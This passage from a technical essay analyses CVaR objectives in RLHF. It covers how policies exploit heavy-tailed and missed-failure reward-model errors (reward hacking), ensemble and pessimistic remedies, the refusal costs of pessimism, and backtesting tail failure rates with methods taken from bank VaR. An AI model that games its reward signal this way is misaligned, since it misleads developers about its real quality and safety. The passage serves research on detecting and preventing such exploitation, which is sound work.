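Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails artificially. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a small reward model for up to 1,500 steps and used a larger reward model as the true reward. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which stretches extreme scores without changing the order of any two answers. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. Because the ranking was unchanged, the size of extreme scores alone can cause this failure. The same transformation stretches low scores too, and at the eighth power it would turn −3 into −6,561. A CVaR objective would therefore avoid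 the inflated high scores but depend heavily on a few inflated low ones.

### Whether the exploit survives under CVaR

Kwa and colleagues considered average reward. The extension to CVaR below is the author's own derivation.

Suppose a policy's CVaR at level α is at least $m$. The α-quantile is at least as high as the average of the rewards below it, so at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the policy's rollouts must score $m$ or more. Under the reference model, that happens with probability $\bar F(m)$. Dividing the rollouts into those above and below $m$ can't increase the divergence between two policies, which gives

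$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1}{\bar F(m)} - h(\alpha), \qquad h(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

At α = 1%, $h$ is only 0.056. For a score that the reference model rarely reaches, the required divergence is therefore large.

Suppose a reward exceeds any score $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference model. The table compares the smallest divergence needed for a 1% CVaR of $t$ with the divergence of the original exploit at $c = 10$. That exploit raises the average reward by about 15.

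| Score $t$ | Share of rollouts above $t$ in the average-reward exploit | Its KL divergence | Smallest KL divergence for a 1% CVaR of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 20.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 41.0 |

The original exploit requires less KL divergence as $t$ grows, while the CVaR version requires more. At a divergence of 0.15, the 1% CVaR cannot rise above the reference model's 19% quantile, regardless of the upper tail. A strict limit on divergence therefore rules out the small-KL exploit under CVaR.

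A mere penalty does not. Consider a policy that writes only answers scoring above $m$, in the same proportions as the reference model. Its CVaR is at least $m$ and its divergence is $\log(1/\bar F(m))$, so the penalised objective is at least

$$m - \beta\log\frac{1}{\bar F(m)}.$$

By definition, this logarithm grows more slowly than $m$ for any heavy-tailed reward, so the objective has no maximum. In the example with $m$ = 1,000 and $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty is about 4 points and the CVaR is at least 1,000. Moving the penalty inside the CVaR doesn't change this, because every answer this policy writes receives the same penalty. With normally distributed scores, the logarithm grows roughly as $m^2/2$, so the penalty eventually exceeds the CVaR.

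The average-reward version of the exploit affects a small, possibly tiny, share of answers, so a developer who reads a few hundred might see nothing wrong. The CVaR version would be obvious because it affects nearly all answers. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, selecting answers only for a very high perceived reward leaves average true quality unchanged. The policy's answers would then be about as good on average as the reference model's, despite their enormous scores.

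Mixing CVaR with the mean protects performance above the tail but brings back the original exploit. The policy can still raise the mean term without limit while diverging very little, and the CVaR term barely changes. The exploit also works if a developer maximises average reward under a CVaR constraint, because a few over-scored rollouts don't violate the constraint.

The missed-failure exploit requires little divergence under every version. It raised the perceived CVaR by 7.5 points at a divergence of about 0.023. Its gain is limited because it can raise the worst scores only to the level of ordinary ones, but that is the whole range that matters for a safety objective. A pure CVaR objective therefore keeps a policy from exploiting a few absurdly high scores, but it does not protect against harmful answers with ordinary scores.

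### Evidence from over-optimisation experiments

Researchers have often seen true and perceived reward diverge during optimisation. The standard method, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, uses a large reward model in place of human judgement. Its "gold" scores provide the preference labels for training a smaller reward model, the proxy, and the policy optimises only the proxy. The gold reward first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or falls.

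Adding preference data improves the achievable reward only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy picked the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest achievable gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

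Their theory caps the gain in true reward at a multiple of $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is now the permitted divergence. Divergence beyond about $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Avoiding bad answers needs far less divergence than finding excellent ones. For example, a policy that stopped writing its worst 1% of answers would diverge by only 0.01. However, the missed-failure exploit needs hardly more divergence than that, so tail objectives are not safe from over-optimisation just because they need little divergence.

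Rubrics don't remove the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall in quality with rubric rewards when it tested policies outside their training distribution.

All of these experiments optimised average reward or picked the highest-scoring answer. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model on CVaR and tracked both perceived and true CVaR during training. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether tail objectives increase exploitation.

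Of the work on CVaR methods, Liu and colleagues' comes closest to testing this, because they had a separate model judge their final policies. The judge scored safety from 0 to 10, and they counted how often one policy beat another. On the film-review task, the untrained model still won 10% to 24% of comparisons. We can learn little from a win rate about how bad the worst answers are. The judge also scored only the final policies, so we can't tell whether true quality peaked earlier and then declined. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a learned score may lead to reward hacking or superficial improvements, and they recommend human evaluation.

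The two-token experiment by Zhao and colleagues has the better measure of failure, because its word list was separate from the reward model. RePULSe's success there suggests that penalising outputs in the lower tail of a learned score can reduce failures that the score does not define. But RePULSe doesn't optimise CVaR. A policy that writes only two tokens also has far fewer ways to word an insult so that a toxicity classifier misses it than a policy that writes whole paragraphs.

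The gold-model method could fill this gap. A developer could train policies on the proxy's CVaR at several risk levels and compute the CVaR of the gold scores at regular intervals during training. The 8,192 answers per prompt that Aouad and colleagues scored would be a large enough sample, since about 82 of them fall in the worst 1%. If the difference between the two CVaRs stayed constant, the errors would be scattered and mostly harmless to the optimisation. If the difference grew, and grew faster at lower α, the policy would be exploiting the errors.

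## Reducing the exploitation of tail errors

Developers can reduce the exploitation of tail errors by buying new labels and correcting the reward model. An investor who has seen only a few bad months cannot collect more of them, so the remedies from finance change the objective so that optimization gains less from chance errors. Developers can use these remedies too, but pessimism about the reward makes a policy less useful, so it is best kept for the uncertainty that remains after the reward model has been corrected.

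### Penalties from portfolio optimisation

A plain CVaR objective treats a well-estimated tail and a badly estimated one alike. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, address this sampling error by ruling out portfolios whose estimated CVaR has a large standard error. With $L$ for a portfolio's loss, $v$ for its VaR and $T$ for the number of observations, they minimise the estimated CVaR subject to

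$$\frac{1}{T\alpha^2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[(L - v)_+\big] \le U.$$

The left side is roughly the squared standard error of the CVaR estimate, and $U$ is a limit the investor chooses. A similar limit applies to the variance of the estimated average return.

They simulated ten stocks over 250 days at α = 5%, which leaves about 12 days in the tail. Without the limits, portfolios with a true return of 0.1% a day had true CVaRs anywhere from 1.3% to 4%. When returns were normally distributed, the limits brought portfolios closer to the best achievable ones, but minimising variance worked better still, because the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given return then also has the lowest CVaR, and variance is easier to estimate. When there was a 5% chance each day of a loss that hit every stock, the limits gave the best average results, and minimising variance did no better than minimising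 CVaR without them. The limits can still fail if the sample contains no shocks, because the standard error and the CVaR are estimated from the same sample and both will look small.

Papp, Caccioli and Kondor (2016), in *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with ℓ2 regularization*, penalise large positions instead. If the weights $w_i$ average one and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, their objective is equivalent to minimising

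$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(w) + \frac{c}{\alpha T}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The apparent gain from a chance pattern is proportional to the position, while the penalty grows with the position's square, so even a small $c$ prevents the unlimited positions described earlier. At α = 2.5%, a well-chosen penalty cuts the data needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about four. For 100 stocks and a 5% error, this reduces the requirement from 7,200 daily observations to about 1,800, which is still seven years of data. With much less data, the penalty determines the portfolio almost alone. The calculation also overstates the benefit of the penalty, because it assumes that all assets are equally good, which makes the equal weights that the penalty pulls towards the right answer.

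Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, minimise the worst risk over a range of estimation errors, and show that this amounts to adding a penalty to the estimated risk. A simple case shows why. Suppose an adversary may shift the asset returns $x_t$ in each period by any vector $\delta_t$ of length up to ε. The adversary can then raise the portfolio's loss in every period by ε times the length of the weight vector, so

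$$\max_{\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon} \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(w;\, x_t + \delta_t) = \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(w;\, x_t) + \varepsilon \|w\|.$$

Guarding against the worst case is thus another way to penalise large positions. Gotoh and colleagues combined a version of the method with a factor model, which explains returns through a few common influences. They report that this gave a better CVaR, less trading and a better return for the risk than plain CVaR minimisation. A related method by Zhu and Fukushima (2009) takes the worst case over whole return distributions.

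The KL penalty is the closest counterpart in policy training to the penalty on positions, but it barely discourages the missed-failure exploit. Penalizing the standard error makes more sense for the reward model than for the rollouts, because new comparisons are harder to get than new rollouts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea by choosing, from several answers, the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound rather than the highest estimate.

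The counterpart of the worst-case portfolio is a policy trained against every reward model that is consistent with the comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses this objective,

$$\max_\pi \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

where Θ is a confidence set for the reward model's parameters. If the reward is a linear function of an answer's features, the inner minimum again becomes a penalty, which is largest for features that the comparisons cover poorly.

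### New labels for the tail

New labels reduce reward-model error directly, and developers should choose which rollouts to label based on the type of error they want to find. False alarms lie below the tail threshold. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly gave −10 to good rollouts that made up 0.5% of all rollouts. At α = 1%, labelling 100 rollouts from the tail would uncover about 50 of these errors, while labelling 100 random rollouts would probably uncover none. Labelling rollouts just above and below the threshold helps check whether the right ones fall in the tail. Annotators should also compare bad answers with each other so that the scores reflect severity.

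Missed failures can score far above the threshold, so labelling the tail won't find them. The best place to look for them is the current policy's output. Suppose again that the reference model writes missed failures in 0.005% of rollouts, and exploitation raises this to 0.5%. Labelling 1,000 random rollouts has about a 5% chance of finding a missed failure before training and a 99% chance afterwards. Exploitation thus makes the errors it relies on easier to find, as long as the developer keeps labelling new rollouts and retraining the reward model on them. One round may not be enough, because the policy can then exploit a different error.

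Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is poorly supported as a guide to which rollouts need labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that choosing comparisons this way did no better than choosing them at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. This finding doesn't count against choosing rollouts by their score, which concentrates labels where errors affect CVaR most.

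Some of the new labels may themselves be wrong. Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons in poorly estimated directions. Let $z_k$ be the difference in features between the rollout in episode $k$ and the reference rollout, and let the matrix $\Sigma_k$ record how much earlier comparisons have covered each direction. The comparison's weight is

$$w_k = \min\left\{1, \frac{\chi}{u_k}\right\}, \qquad u_k = \sqrt{z_k^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} z_k}.$$

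Suppose $u$ is 0.1 for a familiar kind of answer and 1 for a kind that annotators have never compared. At χ = 0.1, comparisons of the familiar kind get full weight and those of the new kind get a tenth of it. Each wrong label can then add at most χ to the learner's uncertainty about the reward. As comparisons of the new kind accumulate, its $u$ falls and later comparisons get more weight.

The weights roughly halved regret in the simulations described earlier. They also helped when the learner had to estimate how the environment responds to its actions, reducing average regret from about 6,000 to 3,600. A serious drawback for rare failures is that the first accurate report of a new kind of failure gets as little weight as a malicious label would, because it lies in a poorly estimated direction. The method suits developers who distrust some of their annotators, but it wastes information when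 labels are reliable and scarce. It also doesn't correct mistakes that all annotators make.

Ni and Lai's learner is optimistic. It follows the policy that achieves the highest CVaR under the most favorable plausible reward function. This works because new labels keep correcting the learner. With a frozen reward model, an optimistic policy would exploit the model's errors, which is an argument for pessimism.

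### Tails over uncertain rewards

So far the tail has consisted of rollouts. A tail measure can also apply to the scores that several plausible reward models give to a single output. If $r_m$ is the score from model $m$ and $\bar r$ the average over models, the two objectives are

$$J_{\text{rollouts}} = \mathrm{CVaR}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\bar r(x,y)\big), \qquad J_{\text{models}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{m}\big(r_m(x,y)\big)\big].$$

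The rollout version guards against bad outputs that the reward model recognises, and the model version guards against outputs that the reward model may have overrated. Suppose a policy writes these four outputs equally often:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull, harmless answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite threat | 5 | 5 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Good, familiar answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
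| Good, unusual answer | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

At α = 25%, the tail over rollouts contains only the dull answer. Training would shift probability away from that answer, and some of it would go to the threat. A tail over the three models at α = 1/3 uses each output's lowest score, so the threat ranks last. The top-ranked output also changes, from the unusual answer under the average to the familiar one under the lowest score. A developer can combine the two tails by giving each output its lowest score and then taking the tail over rollouts, which here contains the threat.

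Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining $M$ reward models are cases or approximations of the exponential risk measure, applied to the scores of one output:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\lambda r_m(x,y)}\right).$$

The formula ranges between the average score and the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it reduces to $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$, which penalises disagreement among the scores. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set λ to $1/\beta$, which ties it to the KL penalty.

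The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when one model's score differs sharply from the rest. At β = 0.2, the full formula gives the polite threat −3.8, while the approximation gives −65.5, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues note that nothing in an ensemble can justify a value below its lowest score. They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are hard to estimate. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. They suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed scores. Since CVaR always lies between the lowest score and the average, it seems safer for small ensembles in general.

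Ensembles help most with outputs unlike the training data, where their members' predictions differ. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that single networks gave spuriously high rewards to some unfamiliar situations in a small simulated environment. An ensemble of five networks lowered these rewards and eliminated the failures they had caused in policies trained from scratch on the learned reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the idea to methods that learn directly from comparisons, by training several models and using the lowest of their implied rewards.

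### UA-PbRL and quantile reward models

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) bases uncertainty about a rollout's reward on how many times the rollout has been compared with others. The method, UA-PbRL, counts each comparison as a win or a loss. If a rollout wins 6 of 10 comparisons, its estimated chance of beating an average rollout has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If it wins 60 of 100, the standard deviation is about 0.05. The reward model learns a distribution of rewards that reflects this difference, and the policy then maximises the CVaR of its total reward at α = 10%. The 10% tail combines uncertainty about the reward with randomness in the environment.

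The experiments tested the method on two simulated robots, an ant and a swimmer, whose shortest route crossed a region where movement was unpredictable. The table shows true CVaR, calculated from the simulator's own reward over 100 episodes (higher is better).

| Method | Ant: mean | Ant: CVaR | Swimmer: mean | Swimmer: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, average reward | −1,815 | −3,092 | −2,822 | −4,513 |
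| Ensemble of five, risk-averse objective | −1,677 | −2,592 | −2,791 | −3,792 |
| UA-PbRL without comparison counts | −2,061 | −2,577 | −2,711 | −3,856 |
| UA-PbRL with average reward | −1,768 | −2,635 | −2,575 | −4,070 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | −2,913 | −3,498 |

UA-PbRL had the best CVaR on both robots, and removing either of its two parts made the CVaR clearly worse. However, the tests suited the method because uncertainty was higher in the dangerous region. Rollouts through that region varied more, so each kind of rollout appeared in fewer comparisons.

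Xu and colleagues argue that harmful text is likewise rare in preference data. They fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons chosen to contain more safe answers than harmful ones. They report that UA-PbRL reduced harmful output more than ordinary RLHF did on 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. However, a method based on counts also penalises good answers that are rare in the data.

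In the earlier *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. A second network weighted the attributes according to the prompt. Using only the mean of the predicted distribution, the model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 90.8 for a similar model without quantiles. Dorka then trained one policy on the mean and another on $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda r}]$, which emphasises low rewards. The risk-averse policy had higher reward quantiles between 5% and 25% and a similar average reward, but the same reward model supplied both the training signal and these measurements.

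Dorka's quantiles describe disagreement between people, not a lack of data. They can lower the reward of an answer that some people find offensive and others excellent. If every annotator overlooks a failure, the predicted distribution will be narrow and centred on a good score.

### Errors that all members share

The main objection to ensembles is that their models can share errors. If all three models in the example had given the polite threat a 5, the average, the lowest score and the CVaR would all be 5. Suppose each of five models misses a tenth of all failures. If they err independently, all five miss only one failure in 100,000, but if they miss the same tenth, the ensemble misses as many as a single model. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish a good output from one that every model overrates by the same amount. Detecting a shared error therefore requires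 outside evidence, such as new human labels.

Afrin and Shihab measure the overlap by the effective number of models. If $J$ models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, this is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

They estimated that four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. If further models were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true number of independent models may be higher in both cases, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by all the models.

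In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) had already found the same weakness. Some forms of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds outperformed single reward models.

Pessimistic ways of combining scores may also add little to a plain average. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and used five reward models to choose among them. At least one answer was correct for 44 problems. Ranking answers by their average score selected a correct one for 12 of these problems, ranking by their lowest score did so for 13, and using the best single model did so for 9. No rule was clearly better than the average, though the sample is too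 small to rule out a modest difference. Most answers were wrong, so the test provides little evidence about rare failures.

### What pessimism costs

Pessimism penalises whatever the comparisons cover poorly, good or bad. Suppose the reward models rate an unusual answer at 6 on average with a standard deviation of 3, and rate a refusal at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that maximises the average minus two standard deviations will refuse, because the refusal scores 0.8 and the answer scores 0. If the answer really is worth 6, the user loses five points of value. In the robot tests, the loss in average reward was modest. Compared with ordinary training, UA-PbRL lowered the swimmer's average reward by 91 and raised its CVaR by 1,015, but UA-PbRL still had the lowest average reward of the seven methods tested on that robot.

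Using the lowest score also multiplies false alarms. Suppose real failures make up 0.5% of rollouts and all five models score them −10, but each model also gives −10 to a different 0.5% of the good rollouts. The lowest score is then −10 for about 3% of all rollouts, and five in six of these are good. Removing every real failure would leave the 1% CVaR at −10, so the objective would not reward the policy for this. Averaging handles this case better, because one −10 and four scores of 5 average to 2, well above the −10 average of the real failures.

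Collecting more labels reduces the penalty that a pessimistic objective applies to uncertain answers. Four times as many comparisons would typically halve the standard deviation of the unusual answer's estimated reward to 1.5. Its pessimistic score would rise from 0 to 3, and the policy would answer the question.

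## Checking that bad rollouts have become rarer

Most published scores for RA-RLHF and RePULSe come from the reward models used to train the policies. Judging a trained policy requires evidence from outside its reward model.

### Perceived and true CVaR at several checkpoints

The easiest outside check uses a judge model that played no part in training, in place of the gold model in the method described earlier. The developer saves the policy at several points during training, has each version answer the same new prompts, and compares the perceived CVaR with the judge's estimate of the true CVaR.

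The table shows what exploitation would look like if failures are worth −10, all other rollouts are worth 5, and α is 1%.

| Training step | Detected failures | Missed failures | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.05% | −2.5 | −3.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.5 | −1.75 | 2.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.40% | 3.5 | −2.5 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.55% | 5 | −3.25 | 8.25 |

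If training had only repaired detected failures, the gap would have stayed at 0.75 instead of widening. With 20,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the standard error of each gap is below one point, so chance can't explain the rise. The true CVaR was best at step 1,000, so the developer should return to that version and correct the reward model before training further. Choosing a checkpoint by the judge's score reintroduces the optimiser's curse, so the chosen version needs a new estimate from new rollouts.

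Each scorer's CVaR must use the worst 1% of rollouts as ranked by that scorer. If the judge rescored only the reward model's worst 1%, that sample would include almost none of the missed failures at step 3,000, and the judge's CVaR would be about 4.9. The two scorers also need a common scale. One way is to fit an increasing function from reward-model scores to judge scores on the reference model's rollouts, then keep it fixed.

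A good result is stronger evidence when the judge differs more from the training signal. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained language models not to reveal a password, using the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. A model could have lowered that probability by leaking the password later in the reply, so they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. The trained models leaked it in none of theirs.

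### Labels from both sides of the threshold

A judge can share the reward model's blind spots, so people should also label some rollouts. Suppose the policy produces 100,000 rollouts at α = 1%, which puts 1,000 below the tail threshold and 99,000 above it. People label 200 from below and find 120 real failures. They label 1,000 from above and find 2. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = 0.01 \cdot \frac{120}{200} + 0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{1000} \approx 0.6\% + 0.2\% = 0.8\%.$$

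About 60% of the rollouts sampled from the reward model's tail, below the threshold, are real failures, which implies roughly 600 detected failures in the batch (95% interval about 530 to 670). The sample from above the threshold implies about 198 more that the reward model missed (95% interval about 24 to 710). Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from above the threshold, even though people labelled five times as many rollouts there.

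Randomly sampling rollouts above the threshold works poorly when missed failures are rarer. If 0.02% of those rollouts are missed failures, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 25% would take about 80,000 labels.

The independent judge can help people choose which rollouts to label. Suppose it flags 500 of the 99,000 rollouts above the threshold, including 15 of the 20 missed failures. People will find those 15 if they label all 500. They should also label a random sample of the other 98,500, because only that sample can reveal failures that both models miss. Finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or almost 300 failures among the 98,500. The judge therefore helps people find failures much more than it helps them limit how many could remain.

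### What a count of zero proves

Failures with probability $p$ are absent from $n$ independent rollouts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 30,000 rollouts, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. One failure raises this upper limit to 1.6 in 10,000, and two raise it to 2.1.

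The bound assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge detects only half of them, the bound doubles. It also assumes that rollouts are independent. A set of 300 prompts with 100 answers each contains 30,000 rollouts, but if failures are concentrated on particular prompts, the effective sample size is 300, and the bound on the share of bad prompts is 1%.

To show that failures have become rarer, we need to compare the new policy with the old one, and a difference of only a few failures is weak evidence. If training didn't change the failure rate, each failure found in two equally large samples would be equally likely to come from either policy. If there were three failures in total, the probability that all three came from the old policy would be 1/8. For five failures it would be 1/32, so five failures before training and none after is fairly good evidence of improvement.

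### Counting breaches

Banks face a similar problem when they check a VaR estimate. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 such breaches. With up to four, the bank is in the green zone and its capital multiplier is 1.5. With five to nine, it is in the amber zone and the multiplier rises to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid the model.

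The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that no single cut-off for the number of breaches makes it rare both to reject an accurate model and to accept an inaccurate one. A rule that rejects models with five or more breaches would reject an accurate model in 10.8% of samples and accept a model with twice the proper breach rate in 43.9%.

Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, describes a likelihood-ratio test from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. For $x$ breaches in $n$ observations and a claimed breach rate $p$, the statistic is

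$$LR = 2\left[x \ln\frac{x/n}{p} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-p}\right].$$

The likelihood ratio $LR$ compares how likely the breach count is under the observed rate and under the claimed rate. If the claim is right, $LR$ exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The test has little power with 250 days of data. In Lopez's simulations, it rejected three models that wrongly assumed constant volatility only 21% to 52% of the time. A version that also tests for breaches on successive days rejected them 25% to 56% of the time.

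For a policy, suppose 1% of 100,000 test rollouts score below −4 according to the independent judge. After release, the developer scores 5,000 answers to real users' prompts and finds 68 below −4, where the estimate implies 50. Then

$$LR = 2\,[\,68 \ln 1.36 + 4932 \ln(0.9864/0.99)\,] \approx 5.9,$$

which a correct estimate would exceed only about 1.5% of the time. The Committee's rule for other sample sizes starts the amber zone where the cumulative probability under the claimed rate reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%. For 5,000 rollouts, amber starts at 62 breaches and red at 78, so this policy is in the amber zone. Low scores are more common in deployment than in testing, and the developer should find out why.

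Policies are easier to test than banks because rollouts are easy to generate. With 5,000 rollouts, a policy with twice the claimed breach rate would almost never stay in the green zone. But if both the threshold and the breaches come from the reward model, the test checks only for sampling error and changes in the prompts, and a policy can pass despite many failures that the reward model missed. Breaches can also cluster in a few prompts or topics, as a bank's can on successive days, and a developer can see this by sorting them by prompt or topic.

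### Why expected shortfall is harder to test

A breach count ignores severity, which is the reason for using CVaR, also called expected shortfall. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) note that CVaR has no equivalent of the sequence of breaches, and they trace the difficulty to a property called elicitability. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring function gives its true value, and no other forecast, the lowest expected penalty. Squared error does this for the mean, and $(\mathbf{1}\{x \le v\} - \alpha)(v - x)$ does it for the $\alpha$-quantile, where $v$ is the forecast and $x$ is the outcome.

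No such function exists for CVaR, as an example with α = 50% shows. Policy F always scores 0. Policy G scores −2 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0, so if a scoring function existed, the forecast 0 would have the lowest expected penalty for each. It would then also have the lowest expected penalty for an even mixture of the two, because the mixture's expected penalty is the average of theirs. But the mixture scores −2 with probability 1/8 and 0 with probability 1/2, so its CVaR is −0.5, not 0.

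*What is the best risk measure in practice?* and other papers of that period discuss the resulting doubts about backtesting. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that the approach based on forecast scores can't test expected shortfall. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, reply that elicitability helps to choose between models and is irrelevant to testing one. Banks have always tested VaR by counting breaches, without using its elicitability. This reply seems right, and Acerbi and Szekely support it with working tests. One of them, for losses $L_t$ over $T$ days, is

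$$Z_2 = 1 - \frac{1}{T\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{L_t\,\mathbf{1}\{L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t\}}{\mathrm{ES}_t}.$$

The test statistic averages zero when the forecasts are right and becomes negative when losses are more frequent or larger than predicted. At α = 2.5% and 250 days, the statistic for a correct model falls below −0.7 about 5% of the time and below −1.8 about once in 10,000 tests. A bank expects 6.25 tail days over that period, so ten tail losses of exactly the predicted size give −0.6 and eleven give −0.76.

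When nearly normal losses were 13.7% larger than forecast, $Z_2$ detected the error in 47% of simulations, compared with 39% for the breach count. When the forecast had the right variance but too thin a tail, both tests usually missed the error. In a later paper, Acerbi and Szekely use what they call a ridge mechanism to explain why such tests can work for variance and expected shortfall, neither of which is elicitable.

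$Z_2$ doesn't carry over directly to learned rewards because it divides losses by a predicted loss, so the result depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Measuring shortfalls below a fixed threshold avoids this problem. Suppose the developer in the example had estimated a CVaR of −5, and the 68 breaches fall below −4 by 95 points in total. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula then gives −4 − 95/(0.01 × 5,000) = −5.9. If no single answer dominates the total, the standard error is about 0.3, so the tail is also worse than estimated.

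Counting breaches at several levels is more robust to a few extreme scores. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) replaces expected shortfall with four quantiles, and *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses the same idea for a joint test. For a policy at α = 1%, the quantiles could be 1%, 0.75%, 0.5% and 0.25%, with 50, 37.5, 25 and 12.5 expected breaches in 5,000 rollouts. More breaches than expected at the 0.25% level alone would mean that the worst answers have become worse.

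Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give functions that score forecasts of the two measures together, which allows a fair comparison between two sets of forecasts. These functions could help a developer choose between networks that predict a policy's tail, but they don't rank policies, because two policies produce different outcomes. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting also discuss the burden of proof. They point out that passing a test means only that the data did not refute the model, and suggest that a bank could instead be required to show that its model beats a standard one, as drug makers do in clinical trials. This idea applies better to policies, since a developer could likewise be required to show that the new policy's tail is better than the old one's.

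### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Ruling out a rate of one in a billion by counting would take three billion rollouts. Some methods can estimate low rates with less computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model but keeps shifting computation towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. Extrapolation can also estimate the risk from untested prompts.

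Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, which describes the few shapes that the far tails of most distributions approach. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer is a failure.
2. Convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
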